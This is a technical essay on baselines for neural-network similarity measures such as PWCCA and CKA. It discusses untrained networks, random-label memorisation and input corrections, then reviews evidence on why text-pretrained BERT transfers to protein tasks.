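A random linear layer scores far above a shuffled baseline, so determining whether learning contributes to a score requires other baselines.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Both layers' activations | The match between inputs | Is the score higher than chance? |
| A layer and the raw inputs | The inputs | One of the two networks | How much of the layer is a linear copy of the input? |
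| Two untrained networks | Inputs and architecture | All learning | How alike do inputs and architecture make networks? |
| A trained and an untrained network | Inputs and architecture | Learning in one network | How much of the trained layer does a random network already have? |
| Two trained networks with different seeds | Inputs, architecture and training | The shared starting weights | How alike are networks that learned the same task? |
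| Networks trained on random labels | Images, architecture and training method | The real link between images and labels | Does the similarity require a pattern that generalises? |

None of these comparisons can replace the others. Raw inputs, for example, are a weaker baseline than an untrained network because they lack the nonlinear features that the network computes. But an untrained network provides those features for only one architecture and one way of choosing the initial weights.

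### Why a trained–untrained score is ambiguous

Suppose a trained network scores 0.6 against an untrained one. The table gives three situations in which this could happen, assuming all layers have the same width and all comparisons use the same inputs.

| Two untrained networks | Trained against untrained | Two trained networks | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None that PWCCA detects |
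| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Both networks changed in the same way |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Each network changed in its own way |

The trained–untrained score is the same in all three situations, so it can't show which one holds. BERT's score of 0.598 against an untrained network on protein sequences is ambiguous in the same way. The third situation is a realistic possibility for BERT, since pre-trained BERT models that differ only in their random seed are far apart under PWCCA.

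The score also depends on which layer supplies the projection weights. If the untrained layer supplies them, the score measures how well the trained network preserves what the untrained layer emphasises, which is mostly the large-scale structure of the inputs. If the trained layer supplies them, the score measures how much of the trained network's dominant activity was available without training. The second version is more relevant to learning, but readers cannot tell which version a paper used if it reports only "the PWCCA score".

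A trained network can likewise be compared with an untrained network that has either the same starting weights or newly initialized weights. If some of the trained network's weights hardly moved during training, it may resemble its own starting point for that reason alone, so newly initialized weights are the better baseline for what an architecture does in general.

### Networks that memorise random labels

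Comparisons with untrained networks show whether training changed a layer, but not whether the change reflects a real pattern in the data, because a network also changes when it memorises. To separate generalisation from memorisation, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on correct labels and five on scrambled labels. All five memorising networks received the same scrambled labels, so they shared a task, as the five generalising networks did.

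The experiment compared pairs of networks layer by layer. Each pair consisted of two generalising networks, two memorising networks, or one of each. In the early layers, all three kinds of pair were about equally similar. In the later layers, generalising networks were more alike, but memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to generalising networks, even though the memorising networks were all trained on the same labels.

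This is good evidence that sharing a task is not enough to make later layers alike. Both groups had the same architecture, images and almost perfect training performance, but a rule connected the images to the labels in only one group. Without that rule, each network apparently memorised the answers in its own way. Even the generalising networks were far from identical in their later layers.

The similarity between networks' early layers is harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues suggest that networks need the same basic feature detectors, such as edge detectors, whatever labels they have to fit. But early layers could also be alike because they are close to the input and pass much of it on, as random layers do. The comparison by layer did not include untrained networks, so it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from learned detectors or from the input.

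The result also depended on the distance measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance didn't show the difference between the groups, presumably because they compare each neuron with the one at the same index in the other network. SVCCA and the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations did show it, but they gave larger distances in the early layers than PWCCA did. Morcos and colleagues say that these two measures overestimate the distance there, which assumes that PWCCA's lower figure is correct.

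### First layers that barely move

Early layers can resemble those of an untrained network even after long training. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks than to one another, but "much less" is relative. The first layer of a trained ten-layer network still had a CKA slightly above 0.8 with its untrained counterpart, according to Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*

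Sharon and Dar tracked single layers for up to 4,000 passes over the training data, long after the networks had fitted it. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network they trained with Adam, the CKA between the first layer and its random starting state remained high throughout. It fell somewhat while the network was learning to classify new images, then rose to nearly 1 after the network had fitted all its training data. At that point the first layer was more similar to a random layer than to itself when the network performed best on new images. It was also similar to random layers other than its own starting state.

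This return towards randomness depended on the network and the details of training. It did not occur in a vision Transformer, or in ResNet-18 when Sharon and Dar used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It also disappeared when the network was too narrow, or when they effectively switched off Adam's adjustment of step sizes by changing one of its settings. It occurred in a two-layer convolutional network trained on only 1,000 images of clothing.

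The first layer may have learned something even when its CKA is high. Sharon and Dar also trained a linear classifier on the layer at each stage and measured how often two such classifiers assigned the same class to blends of training photographs. This measure varied much more than CKA during training. Like CKA, it showed the layer returning towards its random starting state, but the return was temporary, and the layer could differ from that state again by the end. CKA gives most weight to the largest directions, which in a first layer probably reflect broad features such as brightness, so it can stay near 1 while smaller and more useful directions change.

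One of Sharon and Dar's conclusions seems too strong. Chowers and Weiss had found that learned first-layer filters have a typical distribution of energy, very different from that of random filters. Sharon and Dar say their own results show that this isn't true in general. But a layer's filters can change considerably without much effect on its CKA, so the two findings may be compatible.

### Shared structure that is not learned structure

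Mahner and colleagues made all three comparisons from the ambiguity table, on a larger set of networks. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 79 architectures with random weights and broke the activity of each network's second-to-last layer into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns a value of zero or more to every photograph. They then paired the dimensions of each network one-to-one with those of other networks and measured how well the pairs agreed, adjusting for chance.

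| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise gets a score slightly above zero because the adjustment sets agreement below a threshold to zero but keeps the roughly 5 per cent of accidental matches above it.

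Untrained networks agreed with one another at least as well as trained ones did, scoring 0.223 against 0.196. The small difference means little, because one score comes from 79 networks and the other from 162. The score between the two groups was only 0.047, so the structure that trained networks share differs from the structure that untrained networks share. Subtracting an untrained pair's score from a trained pair's score is therefore not a valid way to isolate learning, and the similar scores within each group don't show that training contributed nothing to the agreement among trained networks.

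It is less clear why the untrained networks share dimensions. Mahner and colleagues suggest that different random networks bring out the same statistics of the images. They compared raw pixels only with trained models, so we can't tell from their figures how much untrained networks share beyond the pixels.

They also tested how well the two kinds of structure predicted biological vision. Trained models predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects, with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.162 for untrained ones. In a test where people had chosen the odd one out of three objects, trained models predicted 43.8 per cent of the choices and untrained models 35.2 per cent, barely better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Untrained networks with more widely shared dimensions tended to do somewhat better on the human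 test (a correlation of 0.67), but the differences were small and all these networks were close to guessing. The macaque data showed almost no such relationship (0.06).

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues tried to remove shared input structure from the score. CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs, and their method works on these tables. Let K be the table for one layer and K₀ the table for the raw inputs.

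1. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K by least squares. If ⟨·,·⟩ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, the multiple is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩.
2. Subtract it, leaving K − αK₀.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the result and rescale it, because CKA needs a table that could have come from real activations.
4. Do the same for the other network and compute CKA between the two corrected tables.

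The method assumes that a layer's similarities depend linearly on the similarities in the input. Cui and colleagues checked this on a trained ResNet-18 and found that adding squares and higher powers improved the fit only slightly. The corrected measure is still invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling.

The test compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10. Fifty random networks were made from the ImageNet network, either by adding heavy noise to its weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. A trained pair counted as detected if its similarity was significantly higher than that of random pairs. The table gives the percentage of the 50 trained pairs detected.

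| Block of layers | CKA, noisy weights | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noisy weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction clearly helps in blocks 3 and 4, but in the second half of the network, almost no trained pair was detectably more alike than random pairs, with or without the correction. The trained networks may really have diverged there, since they had learned different classes. Alternatively, the random networks may have looked alike for reasons unrelated to the raw pixels. Heavy noise produces much larger weights than a normal random start, which could let a few directions dominate the activity in every such network. Repeating the test with ordinary initial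 weights would help decide between these explanations.

### Can the correction be applied to PWCCA?

Cui and colleagues designed their correction for measures that compare tables of similarities between inputs, and tested it on CKA and a related method. PWCCA compares neurons instead, so the correction doesn't apply to it directly.

The nearest equivalent is to predict every neuron from the raw inputs by linear regression, keep only the part that the regression can't predict, and run PWCCA on what is left:

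X̃ = X − Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

and likewise for Y. Statisticians call the CCA version of this partial canonical correlation. It treats a random linear layer correctly, because nothing remains of the layer once its inputs have been removed. For the token vectors of a language model, it amounts to subtracting each token's average activation, which leaves only the effect of context and position.

This regression removes much more than the correction for CKA does. Cui and colleagues subtract a multiple of one table, whereas the regression removes every linear function of the input, including any that the networks learned to use. Suppose two networks learned to amplify the same faint direction in the photographs because it separated cats from dogs. The regression would remove that direction from both layers, along with the similarity that came from learning it.

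Removing p input dimensions by regression also raises the mean squared correlation expected by chance between two layers of width d, from d/(n − 1) to d/(n − 1 − p), where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 768 neurons, the root mean square rises from 0.28 to 0.33. With 3,000 photographs, nothing would be left to compare, because the 3,072 pixel values could predict every neuron perfectly. Reducing the inputs to their largest principal components would avoid this, but would not remove all of the input structure.

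A second route follows from equations that Kornblith and colleagues derived. The regression version of PWCCA, which squares both the loadings and the correlations, equals CKA between the table for X and the table for a whitened Y, apart from a scaling factor. Because it compares two tables, a correction like that of Cui and colleagues could be applied to it. The raw inputs would probably have to be whitened too before being subtracted from Y's table, since whitening gives small directions the same weight as large ones. Cui and colleagues did not test anything like this, and it would correct a closely related measure rather than PWCCA itself.

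Both approaches still need an untrained baseline, because random networks also share nonlinear functions of their inputs. It would be safest to apply the same correction to trained and untrained pairs and compare the results.

### An untrained network's lead in the visual cortex

Several studies have reported that untrained convolutional networks match activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images, at least as well as trained networks do. This would suggest that architecture alone accounts for much of early vision. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) re-examined one such result, also Leutenegger's, and found that it depended on how the brain data had been normalised.

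The original analysis used brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images. It applied representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how different the brain's responses are for every pair of images, does the same for the network's responses, and correlates the two sets of differences. The untrained network scored 0.030 higher than a trained one.

| Brain data | Treatment | Untrained network's lead |
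|---|---|---|
| First dataset, 3 people | Standardised over the whole experiment | +0.030 |
| First dataset, 3 people | Average response in the session removed | +0.005 |
| First dataset, 3 people | Not normalised | +0.100 |
| Second dataset, 8 people | Not normalised | +0.116 |
| Second dataset, 8 people | Not normalised, but effect of response strength removed | −0.009 |

The untrained network's lead came from a pattern of average activity present in the response to every image. Images that evoked a strong response contained more of this common pattern, so they came out as similar in the analysis whatever they depicted. In V1, response strength depends largely on an image's contrast. Response strength also dominated the differences between images more in the untrained network than in the trained one, so the untrained network appeared to be the better match. With the standard normalisation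 of the second dataset, the untrained network was not the better match in any of 28 ways of doing the analysis.

Leutenegger also used a regression to predict each point in V1 from the networks' activations. The trained network led in both datasets, by 0.021 to 0.045 in the first. But simple measurements of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks, so the trained network's lead is weak evidence that it had learned anything specific to V1. The study's other limits include its small number of subjects and the failure of 24 of its 88 advance predictions, which Leutenegger reports in full.

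PWCCA would not make this error because it subtracts each neuron's average before comparing networks. The study also raises a problem that does affect PWCCA: "untrained" can describe more than one network. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that standardises each neuron's values using stored averages. In a new network those averages are placeholders, so the step does almost nothing. Passing some images through the network sets the averages properly without changing the weights.

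Leutenegger tested both versions. In one person's data, the two untrained networks differed by 0.047 under RSA but by only 0.002 under the regression. The RSA difference was larger than the 0.028 between the original untrained network and the trained one. In these networks the normalisation comes before the nonlinearity, so it changes both a neuron's scale and which inputs the neuron sets to zero. Either change can alter a PWCCA score, so a paper that uses an untrained baseline should state how it handled these stored values.

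### Reading out features without training

Other methods also find information in networks with random weights. Mahner and colleagues used the first layer of an untrained ResNet-50 to predict the dimensions they had found in trained models. They then tested how well the accuracy of these predictions identified the dimensions that people had labelled as visual, such as those for colour or texture. The score was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For dimensions labelled as having a shared meaning, such as animals or food, it was 0.45. The untrained features contained information about the appearance of objects but apparently little about their meaning.

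This distinction is easy to miss in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and to versions of the same models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often judge these features automatically, by having another language model describe each one and testing how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

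In many settings, the random models produced features with explanation scores similar to those of the trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. Even for the random models, the autoencoders were trained. A likely explanation for the similarity is that text already has plenty of structure. An untrained Transformer still gives each token its own vector, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomised models as a baseline and measuring how abstract features are, because a high average explanation score doesn't show that a model learned its features.

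## A text-trained BERT and untrained networks on protein sequences

Kao and Lee found that BERT, though pre-trained only on text, classified proteins better after fine-tuning than a randomly initialized model did. They also used PWCCA to compare the networks' last layers before fine-tuning, and found that BERT's was more similar to a protein-trained network's than to an untrained network's. They suggested that this similarity helps explain BERT's success. The fine-tuning result holds for several models of BERT's size, but the evidence for the explanation is weak.

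### Writing proteins in BERT's vocabulary

Assigning a different arbitrary token to each amino acid turns a protein into a string that BERT can process. Kao and Lee put a randomly initialised linear classifier on top of the network and fine-tuned all the weights. Six runs with different choices of tokens gave similar results, except that BERT did no better than a network started from random weights when the tokens were ones that the vocabulary reserves but that never occur in pre-training.

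Three of the tasks used proteins. They were to predict where in the cell a protein belongs (localisation), how well it keeps its shape (stability), and how brightly variants of green fluorescent protein glow (fluorescence). Four tasks used DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters, and one was to identify the composer of a piano piece from its sequence of pitches.

Kao and Lee also tested an intermediate case, in which they replaced every token in GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, with the token 1,000 places later in the vocabulary. This preserves the structure of each sentence, but what BERT learned about individual words no longer applies. BERT averaged 66.6 on the altered tasks, compared with 53.2 for a randomly initialized model and 80.9 for BERT on the original English. The randomly initialized model did slightly better than BERT on one altered task, judging the sentiment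 of film reviews.

### Text pre-training against a random start

The table gives average test scores on the non-text data. The averages use 100 times the rank correlation for fluorescence and stability, and percentage accuracy for the other tasks.

| Starting weights | Protein | DNA | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.4 | 85.8 | 35.7 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 | 86.1 | 35.2 |
| ALBERT | 63.5 | 83.0 | 30.5 |
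| Chinese BERT | 62.1 | 86.2 | 32.1 |
| BERT with new random word embeddings | 57.1 | 85.0 | 30.1 |
| Random start | 49.5 | 77.7 | 22.8 |

All four text-trained models beat random initialization on every kind of data. On proteins, they came fairly close to PLUS, a Transformer pre-trained on protein sequences, which averaged 69.3.

Two thirds of BERT's advantage on proteins came from fluorescence, where it scored 58.4 and the randomly initialised network scored 28.4. The gaps were 8.4 points on stability and 6.3 on localisation. On fluorescence, the randomly initialised network's training loss soon stopped falling, so part of BERT's advantage there came from being easier to train. Easier training does not explain all of BERT's advantage, because when Kao and Lee used only 1 per cent of the training data, both networks fitted it almost perfectly and BERT still did better on new examples in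 most tasks.

Kao and Lee chose the learning rate and optimiser that best suited the randomly initialised model, so the comparison was fair to it in that respect. But they did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, a precaution that randomly initialised Transformers often need.

The advantage also disappeared in a larger model. BERT-large averaged 43.6 on proteins, against 43.2 for a randomly initialized model of the same size, and it did worse on DNA, with 70.4 against 74.5. Its scores varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 41.8 on stability, that some runs probably failed to train. The result may reflect the training settings more than text pre-training, but it still limits the claim to models of BERT's ordinary size.

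### The similarity scores before fine-tuning

PLUS has the same architecture as BERT. Kao and Lee ran protein sequences through BERT, PLUS and untrained networks with the same architecture, without fine-tuning any of them, and computed PWCCA scores between their last layers.

| Pair | Fluorescence | Stability | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and PLUS | 0.729 | 0.634 | 0.504 |
| BERT and untrained | 0.598 | 0.545 | 0.362 |
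| PLUS and untrained | 0.461 | 0.405 | 0.322 |
| Two untrained | 0.434 | 0.388 | 0.387 |

Their caption mistakenly gives the possible range of PWCCA as −1 to 1. PWCCA as Morcos and colleagues defined it can't be negative, so a reader who takes 0 as the middle of the scale will overrate a score of 0.4.

BERT was more similar to PLUS than to an untrained network on all three datasets, by 0.131, 0.089 and 0.142. The BERT–PLUS score also exceeded the score between two untrained networks, by 0.295, 0.246 and 0.117. The two trained networks therefore share something that the untrained ones mostly lack, whatever the cause.

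The other rows are harder to interpret. On localisation, two untrained networks were more alike than either trained network was to an untrained one, as expected if training moves a network away from its random state. On fluorescence and stability, however, BERT was more similar to an untrained network than two untrained networks were to each other, by about 0.16 in both cases. A plausible explanation is that BERT's last layer has some property that raises its PWCCA score against almost anything. Learning English is unlikely to have made BERT more like a typical random network.

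Suppose each network had a fixed tendency to score high or low, whatever network it was compared with. The expected BERT–PLUS score would then be the BERT–untrained score plus the PLUS–untrained score minus the untrained–untrained score, which gives 0.625, 0.562 and 0.297. The actual scores are higher by 0.104, 0.072 and 0.207. Similarity scores need not add up this way, but this rough calculation suggests that BERT and PLUS have some similarity specific to the pair, and that it amounts to about 0.1 or less on fluorescence and stability.

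### What the paper leaves out

Kao and Lee do not report how many proteins they used for the comparison, or whether each row of the activation matrix represented a whole protein or a single amino acid. They also do not report how many untrained networks they compared or which network supplied the projection weights. Their appendix describes the fine-tuning in detail but omits this information too.

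The number of rows determines the chance score. With 4,000 independent rows and layers of 768 neurons, the root mean square of the chance correlations is 0.44 and the chance PWCCA score is 0.38, almost exactly what two untrained networks scored on stability. With 3,100 rows, the chance score is 0.43, the same as their score on fluorescence. Depending on the number of rows, chance could therefore account for almost all of the similarity between untrained networks on these two datasets, or almost none of it.

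The dataset sizes narrow this down a little. The next table gives the chance score for each possible choice, assuming that each protein contributed one row.

| Proteins used | Fluorescence | Stability | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Whole validation set | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Whole test set | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Lowest reported score | 0.434 | 0.388 | 0.322 |

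Related layers should not score far below chance, which rules out the stability and localisation validation sets and the localisation test set as the source of the scores. If Kao and Lee used the full training sets, most of each score reflects a real relationship. If they used a sample of a few thousand proteins, much less of it does. Even the full fluorescence set is less varied than its 21,446 sequences suggest, because they are all versions of one protein.

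The chance score cannot explain why BERT scored higher with PLUS than with an untrained network, because all the layers have the same width and presumably received the same proteins. But it does affect how impressive the scores look. If the chance score was 0.16, calibrating the fluorescence scores roughly as Gröger and colleagues propose gives 0.68 for BERT and PLUS and 0.52 for BERT and an untrained network. If it was 0.43, the calibrated scores are 0.52 and 0.29, respectively.

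A separate problem is that the table has only one number per pair, with no spread across seeds. A margin of 0.089 on stability would mean little if different untrained networks scored from 0.50 to 0.60 against BERT, but a lot if they all scored within 0.01 of each other. Such a narrow spread is quite possible because the measure averages hundreds of correlations.

Fluorescence has the highest score in every row, even when both networks are untrained. Most of its sequences differ from one another at only a few positions. The effects of a few substitutions on a layer may be roughly additive, and CCA can match additive responses however the two networks' weights differ.

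### Does the similarity explain the transfer?

If BERT adapts well to proteins because it resembles PLUS, it should benefit most on the datasets where it resembles PLUS most. The raw similarity scores fit this prediction, since both BERT's similarity to PLUS and its advantage over a random start were largest on fluorescence and smallest on localisation. But the margin by which BERT's similarity to PLUS exceeded an untrained network's does not fit, because it was largest on localisation, where BERT gained least. Three datasets with different scoring systems can't settle the question.

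A better test would compare different networks on the same task. Kao and Lee had already fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT, Chinese BERT and several models pre-trained on artificial data. They could have measured each model's similarity to PLUS before fine-tuning and checked whether that similarity predicted the final score. With only BERT in the comparison, any other difference between BERT and an untrained network could be the real cause.

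BERT also gained 8.1 points on DNA and 12.9 on music, but the study includes no similarity scores for either. A full explanation of the transfer should account for these gains too, and resemblance to a protein model does not obviously explain them.

Kao and Lee found one piece of evidence against a close resemblance between BERT and PLUS in the networks' attention maps, which show how much each token draws on every other token. They paired the maps of two networks layer by layer to minimise the total difference. In almost every layer, BERT's maps differed more from those of PLUS than from those of an untrained network, both before and after fine-tuning.

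This is weaker evidence against shared attention patterns than it seems. An untrained BERT spreads its attention almost evenly, and an even spread is fairly close to any other pattern. Suppose BERT divides its attention equally between the first two of four tokens, and PLUS between the last two. The sum of the absolute differences between them is 2. An untrained network that gives each token a quarter of its attention differs from each of them by only 1. The attention patterns of trained networks would have to match quite closely to be nearer to each other than to an even spread.

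BERT with new random word embeddings averaged 57.1 on proteins, against 64.4 with the original ones. The meanings of the words can't explain the drop, because the choice of tokens was arbitrary. The later layers may instead depend on the size of the trained embeddings or the distances between them. Nearly all of the drop was on fluorescence, where the score fell from 58.4 to 37.4, while the stability score did not fall. The intermediate layers therefore provide much of the benefit by themselves, at least on some tasks.

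Kao and Lee also fine-tuned models pre-trained on random tokens, artificial strings of matching tokens, or Kannada, a language of south-western India.

| Pre-training data | Fluorescence | Stability | Localisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 29.4 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 36.6 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 49.3 |
| Matching tokens, not nested | 36.8 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
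| Matching tokens, nested like brackets | 47.9 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 57.0 |
| Kannada | 47.0 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 60.4 |

They conclude from Kannada's lead that natural language may share something with proteins beyond hierarchical structure. The table gives at least as much reason to emphasize how well nested brackets did. The brackets have no meaning or biological content, yet they produced about 70 per cent of Kannada's average gain. Kannada's remaining lead comes mostly from the stability task, on which other models' scores varied by several points between runs.

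*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in small Transformers. Pre-training on balanced brackets raised their accuracy at retrieving an item from a long list from 10 to 98 per cent. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the artificial sequences used to pre-train the best models. Evidently a network can learn to track relationships between distant tokens from data with no content, and that skill could be useful for proteins even if proteins do not resemble language.

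### Other reasons why BERT and PLUS might score high

PWCCA gives more weight to large directions, and training may create a few very large ones. For example, a layer might have 10 directions of size 30 and 758 of size 1, each confined to its own neuron. If the large ones correlate at 0.95 with another network and the rest at a chance level of 0.4, the PWCCA score is 0.56, while the plain mean is 0.41. Ten directions out of 768 would be enough to produce a margin as large as BERT's. This could also explain why BERT scored surprisingly high against untrained networks, if the PWCCA weights were computed from BERT's activations.

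Those directions might encode something simple, such as token position or sequence length. BERT and PLUS both learned to use position, and a layer that encodes position can also encode length. Length varies widely among the natural proteins in the localisation data but hardly at all among variants of green fluorescent protein, so it poorly explains the high fluorescence scores if each protein contributed one row. If each amino acid contributed a row, position could affect the scores on every dataset.

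Both networks also learned to fill in masked tokens. This shared objective might make their last layers similar whatever the data, for example by making the final activations at each position useful for predicting the token there.

Finally, training changes the size of the weights. An untrained BERT draws its weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and training on any rich dataset may enlarge the same components. Two networks with similarly enlarged weights could mix information from neighbouring tokens to a similar degree, even if neither had learned anything that would help with the other's task.

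Each explanation predicts a different result in an experiment that needs little or no new training.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A few dominant directions | Remove the largest principal components from both layers | BERT's margin disappears |
| Position and length | Compare proteins of equal length, and subtract the average activity at each position | BERT's margin disappears |
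| Training objective | Score PLUS against the model pre-trained on random tokens | That model scores as high as BERT |
| Weight size | Shuffle the weights within each of BERT's matrices, then score it against PLUS | Shuffled BERT scores as high as intact BERT |

Scrambling the order of amino acids within each protein would be another useful check. If the BERT–PLUS score stayed the same, the similarity would come mainly from how both networks respond to the amount of each amino acid in a protein.

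Masked prediction of random tokens raised the average fine-tuning result by only 0.8 points, so the training objective alone does not produce the transfer. The objective could still produce the similarity, and if it does, that is a good reason not to treat the similarity as the cause of the transfer.

### How much does weight size matter?

Researchers have tested whether weight size explains transfer, but not whether it explains the PWCCA scores. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and trained only the input and output layers, position embeddings and normalisation parameters. One task was to assign proteins to one of 1,195 folds, with whole evolutionary groups kept out of the training data.

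| Frozen weights | Accuracy on protein folds (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pre-trained on text | 12.7 |
| Random, with GPT-2's mean and standard deviation in each layer | 11.0 |
| Random, with the usual settings | 9.3 |
| Pre-trained to recall strings of bits | 7.8 |
| Pre-trained on images | 7.5 |

Copying only the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights recovered half of its advantage. Lu and colleagues conclude that better initialisation can't account for the benefit of language pre-training, which is fair for their image tasks but less well supported for proteins. However, the models trained on bits and images did worse than random weights, so not just any pre-training helps. All these accuracies are low, and a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, reached 12 per cent.

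On English tasks, *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) found that initialising a model to match the mean and standard deviation of each set of weights in a synthetically pre-trained model gave on average 39 per cent of the benefit of ordinary pre-training. But when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their pre-trained models, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement, accuracy on algorithmic tasks fell sharply. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) likewise found that pre-training on patterns generated by simple rules beat an initialisation that copied only basic weight statistics.

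Weight size therefore seems to explain part of the benefit in some settings and little in others. The bit and image results also suggest that the arrangement of the weights can hurt as well as help.

### A head start and some reused attention heads

The closest recent counterpart to the fine-tuning experiment is *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), which trained the chat model Qwen3-8B to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A separate protein-trained network, ESM-C, first turned each amino acid into a vector, so Qwen did not have to process raw sequences. In a small test with about 2,000 training proteins, *RumiFold* compared different starting weights using lDDT, a measure of local accuracy from 0 to 1.

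Text pre-training helped when Qwen's original weights were frozen and only small added components were trained. After 4,000 updates, Qwen outperformed a Transformer trained from scratch with the same number of trainable weights by 0.054, and a version of Qwen with shuffled weights by 0.075. The size of the effect varied between the two seeds.

When all the weights were trained, as in Kao and Lee's experiments, text pre-training helped only early in training. Qwen was 0.08 to 0.09 ahead after 4,000 updates, but the lead was gone by 16,000, and the released Qwen weights finished below a random start in both seeds. Some of BERT's advantage on proteins might also have disappeared with more training. The experiments with 1 per cent of the data suggest that some would have remained, because the randomly initialised model had fully fit its training data and still did worse on new examples.

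Lu, Bau and Jin also found a mechanism involving Qwen's attention heads, the units that determine which other tokens the model draws on. After training, some heads linked amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Ten heads did this in all eight versions of the model they examined, three of which were trained separately. In the original Qwen, seven of those ten link a word to an earlier copy of the same word, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Disabling the seven lowered the lDDT by 0.18 in models trained only to fold, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in those also trained on other tasks.

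Without the added components, none of Qwen's heads tracked contacts well, even on the same proteins. The useful part was a way of searching for matching tokens that training could redirect, and before that training Qwen did not process proteins as a folding model does. A text model could therefore adapt well to proteins even if its PWCCA score against a protein model was very low before fine-tuning, or adapt badly even if the score was high.

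### DNA pairs and frozen text models

Token matching may also explain a result on DNA. Wang (2024), in *Can linguists better understand DNA?*, fine-tuned text models to judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing, then tested them, with no training on the DNA task, on whether two short stretches of DNA were similar. GPT-2 was right 78 per cent of the time, BERT 84 per cent and a multilingual BERT 89 per cent. All three were close to chance at matching a DNA sequence to the protein it encodes.

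The pattern makes sense if the models were comparing strings. Similar DNA sequences share long runs of letters, so counting shared runs would probably do well. DNA and protein use different alphabets, so matching them requires the genetic code. The results also varied widely across random seeds. GPT-2's accuracy on sequences of about 150 letters ranged from 52 to 79 per cent, with a mean of 64, while its accuracy on French sentences varied by only six points. Wang used the best run of each set in a later comparison, so that comparison shows possible results, not typical ones.

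A follow-up, *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025), tested models whose classifier was still random. A GPT-2 pre-trained on DNA and protein sequences matched them correctly 63 per cent of the time without fine-tuning. But a random classifier has not learned which output means "match", so its accuracy should fall below 50 per cent about as often as above. The average accuracy over many random classifiers would be more informative than the accuracy of one.

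In *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning*, Vinod, Chen and Das (2023) left an English BERT unchanged and trained only a mapping that represents each amino acid as a mixture of English word embeddings. In their main table, this model predicts secondary structure (local shapes such as helices) with 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.1 for a model trained on proteins and 62.3 for an LSTM trained from scratch. The corresponding figures for toxicity are 96.1, 93.7 and 68.9.

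Their supplementary tables are less favourable to the reprogrammed BERT. In one of them, it scores 89.3 per cent on toxicity, while an LSTM given the same 8,153 training sequences scores 93.7. The baselines also do not include an untrained BERT. That comparison is needed to show that training on English contributed anything, because Lu and colleagues found that a frozen random Transformer achieved nearly three quarters of frozen GPT-2's accuracy on protein folds. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (2022) extended reprogramming to filling gaps in antibody sequences. *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning* (2023) had the lowest error on seven of ten varied tasks by first aligning the new data with the pre-training data and then fine-tuning the whole network.

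Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested transfer in the other direction, from proteins to language, which one might expect if the two had a deep structure in common. They trained small GPT-2-style models on protein sequences and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Training on proteins first improved word prediction only modestly, about as much as training on sequences of random numbers did, and less than training on piano music or artificial grammars. It also barely changed the attention weights, so these small models may have learned little from proteins that could transfer. The study leaves open what a model the size of PLUS, trained with a masked objective, would transfer to language.

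## Pre-trained and random starts compared after training on new data

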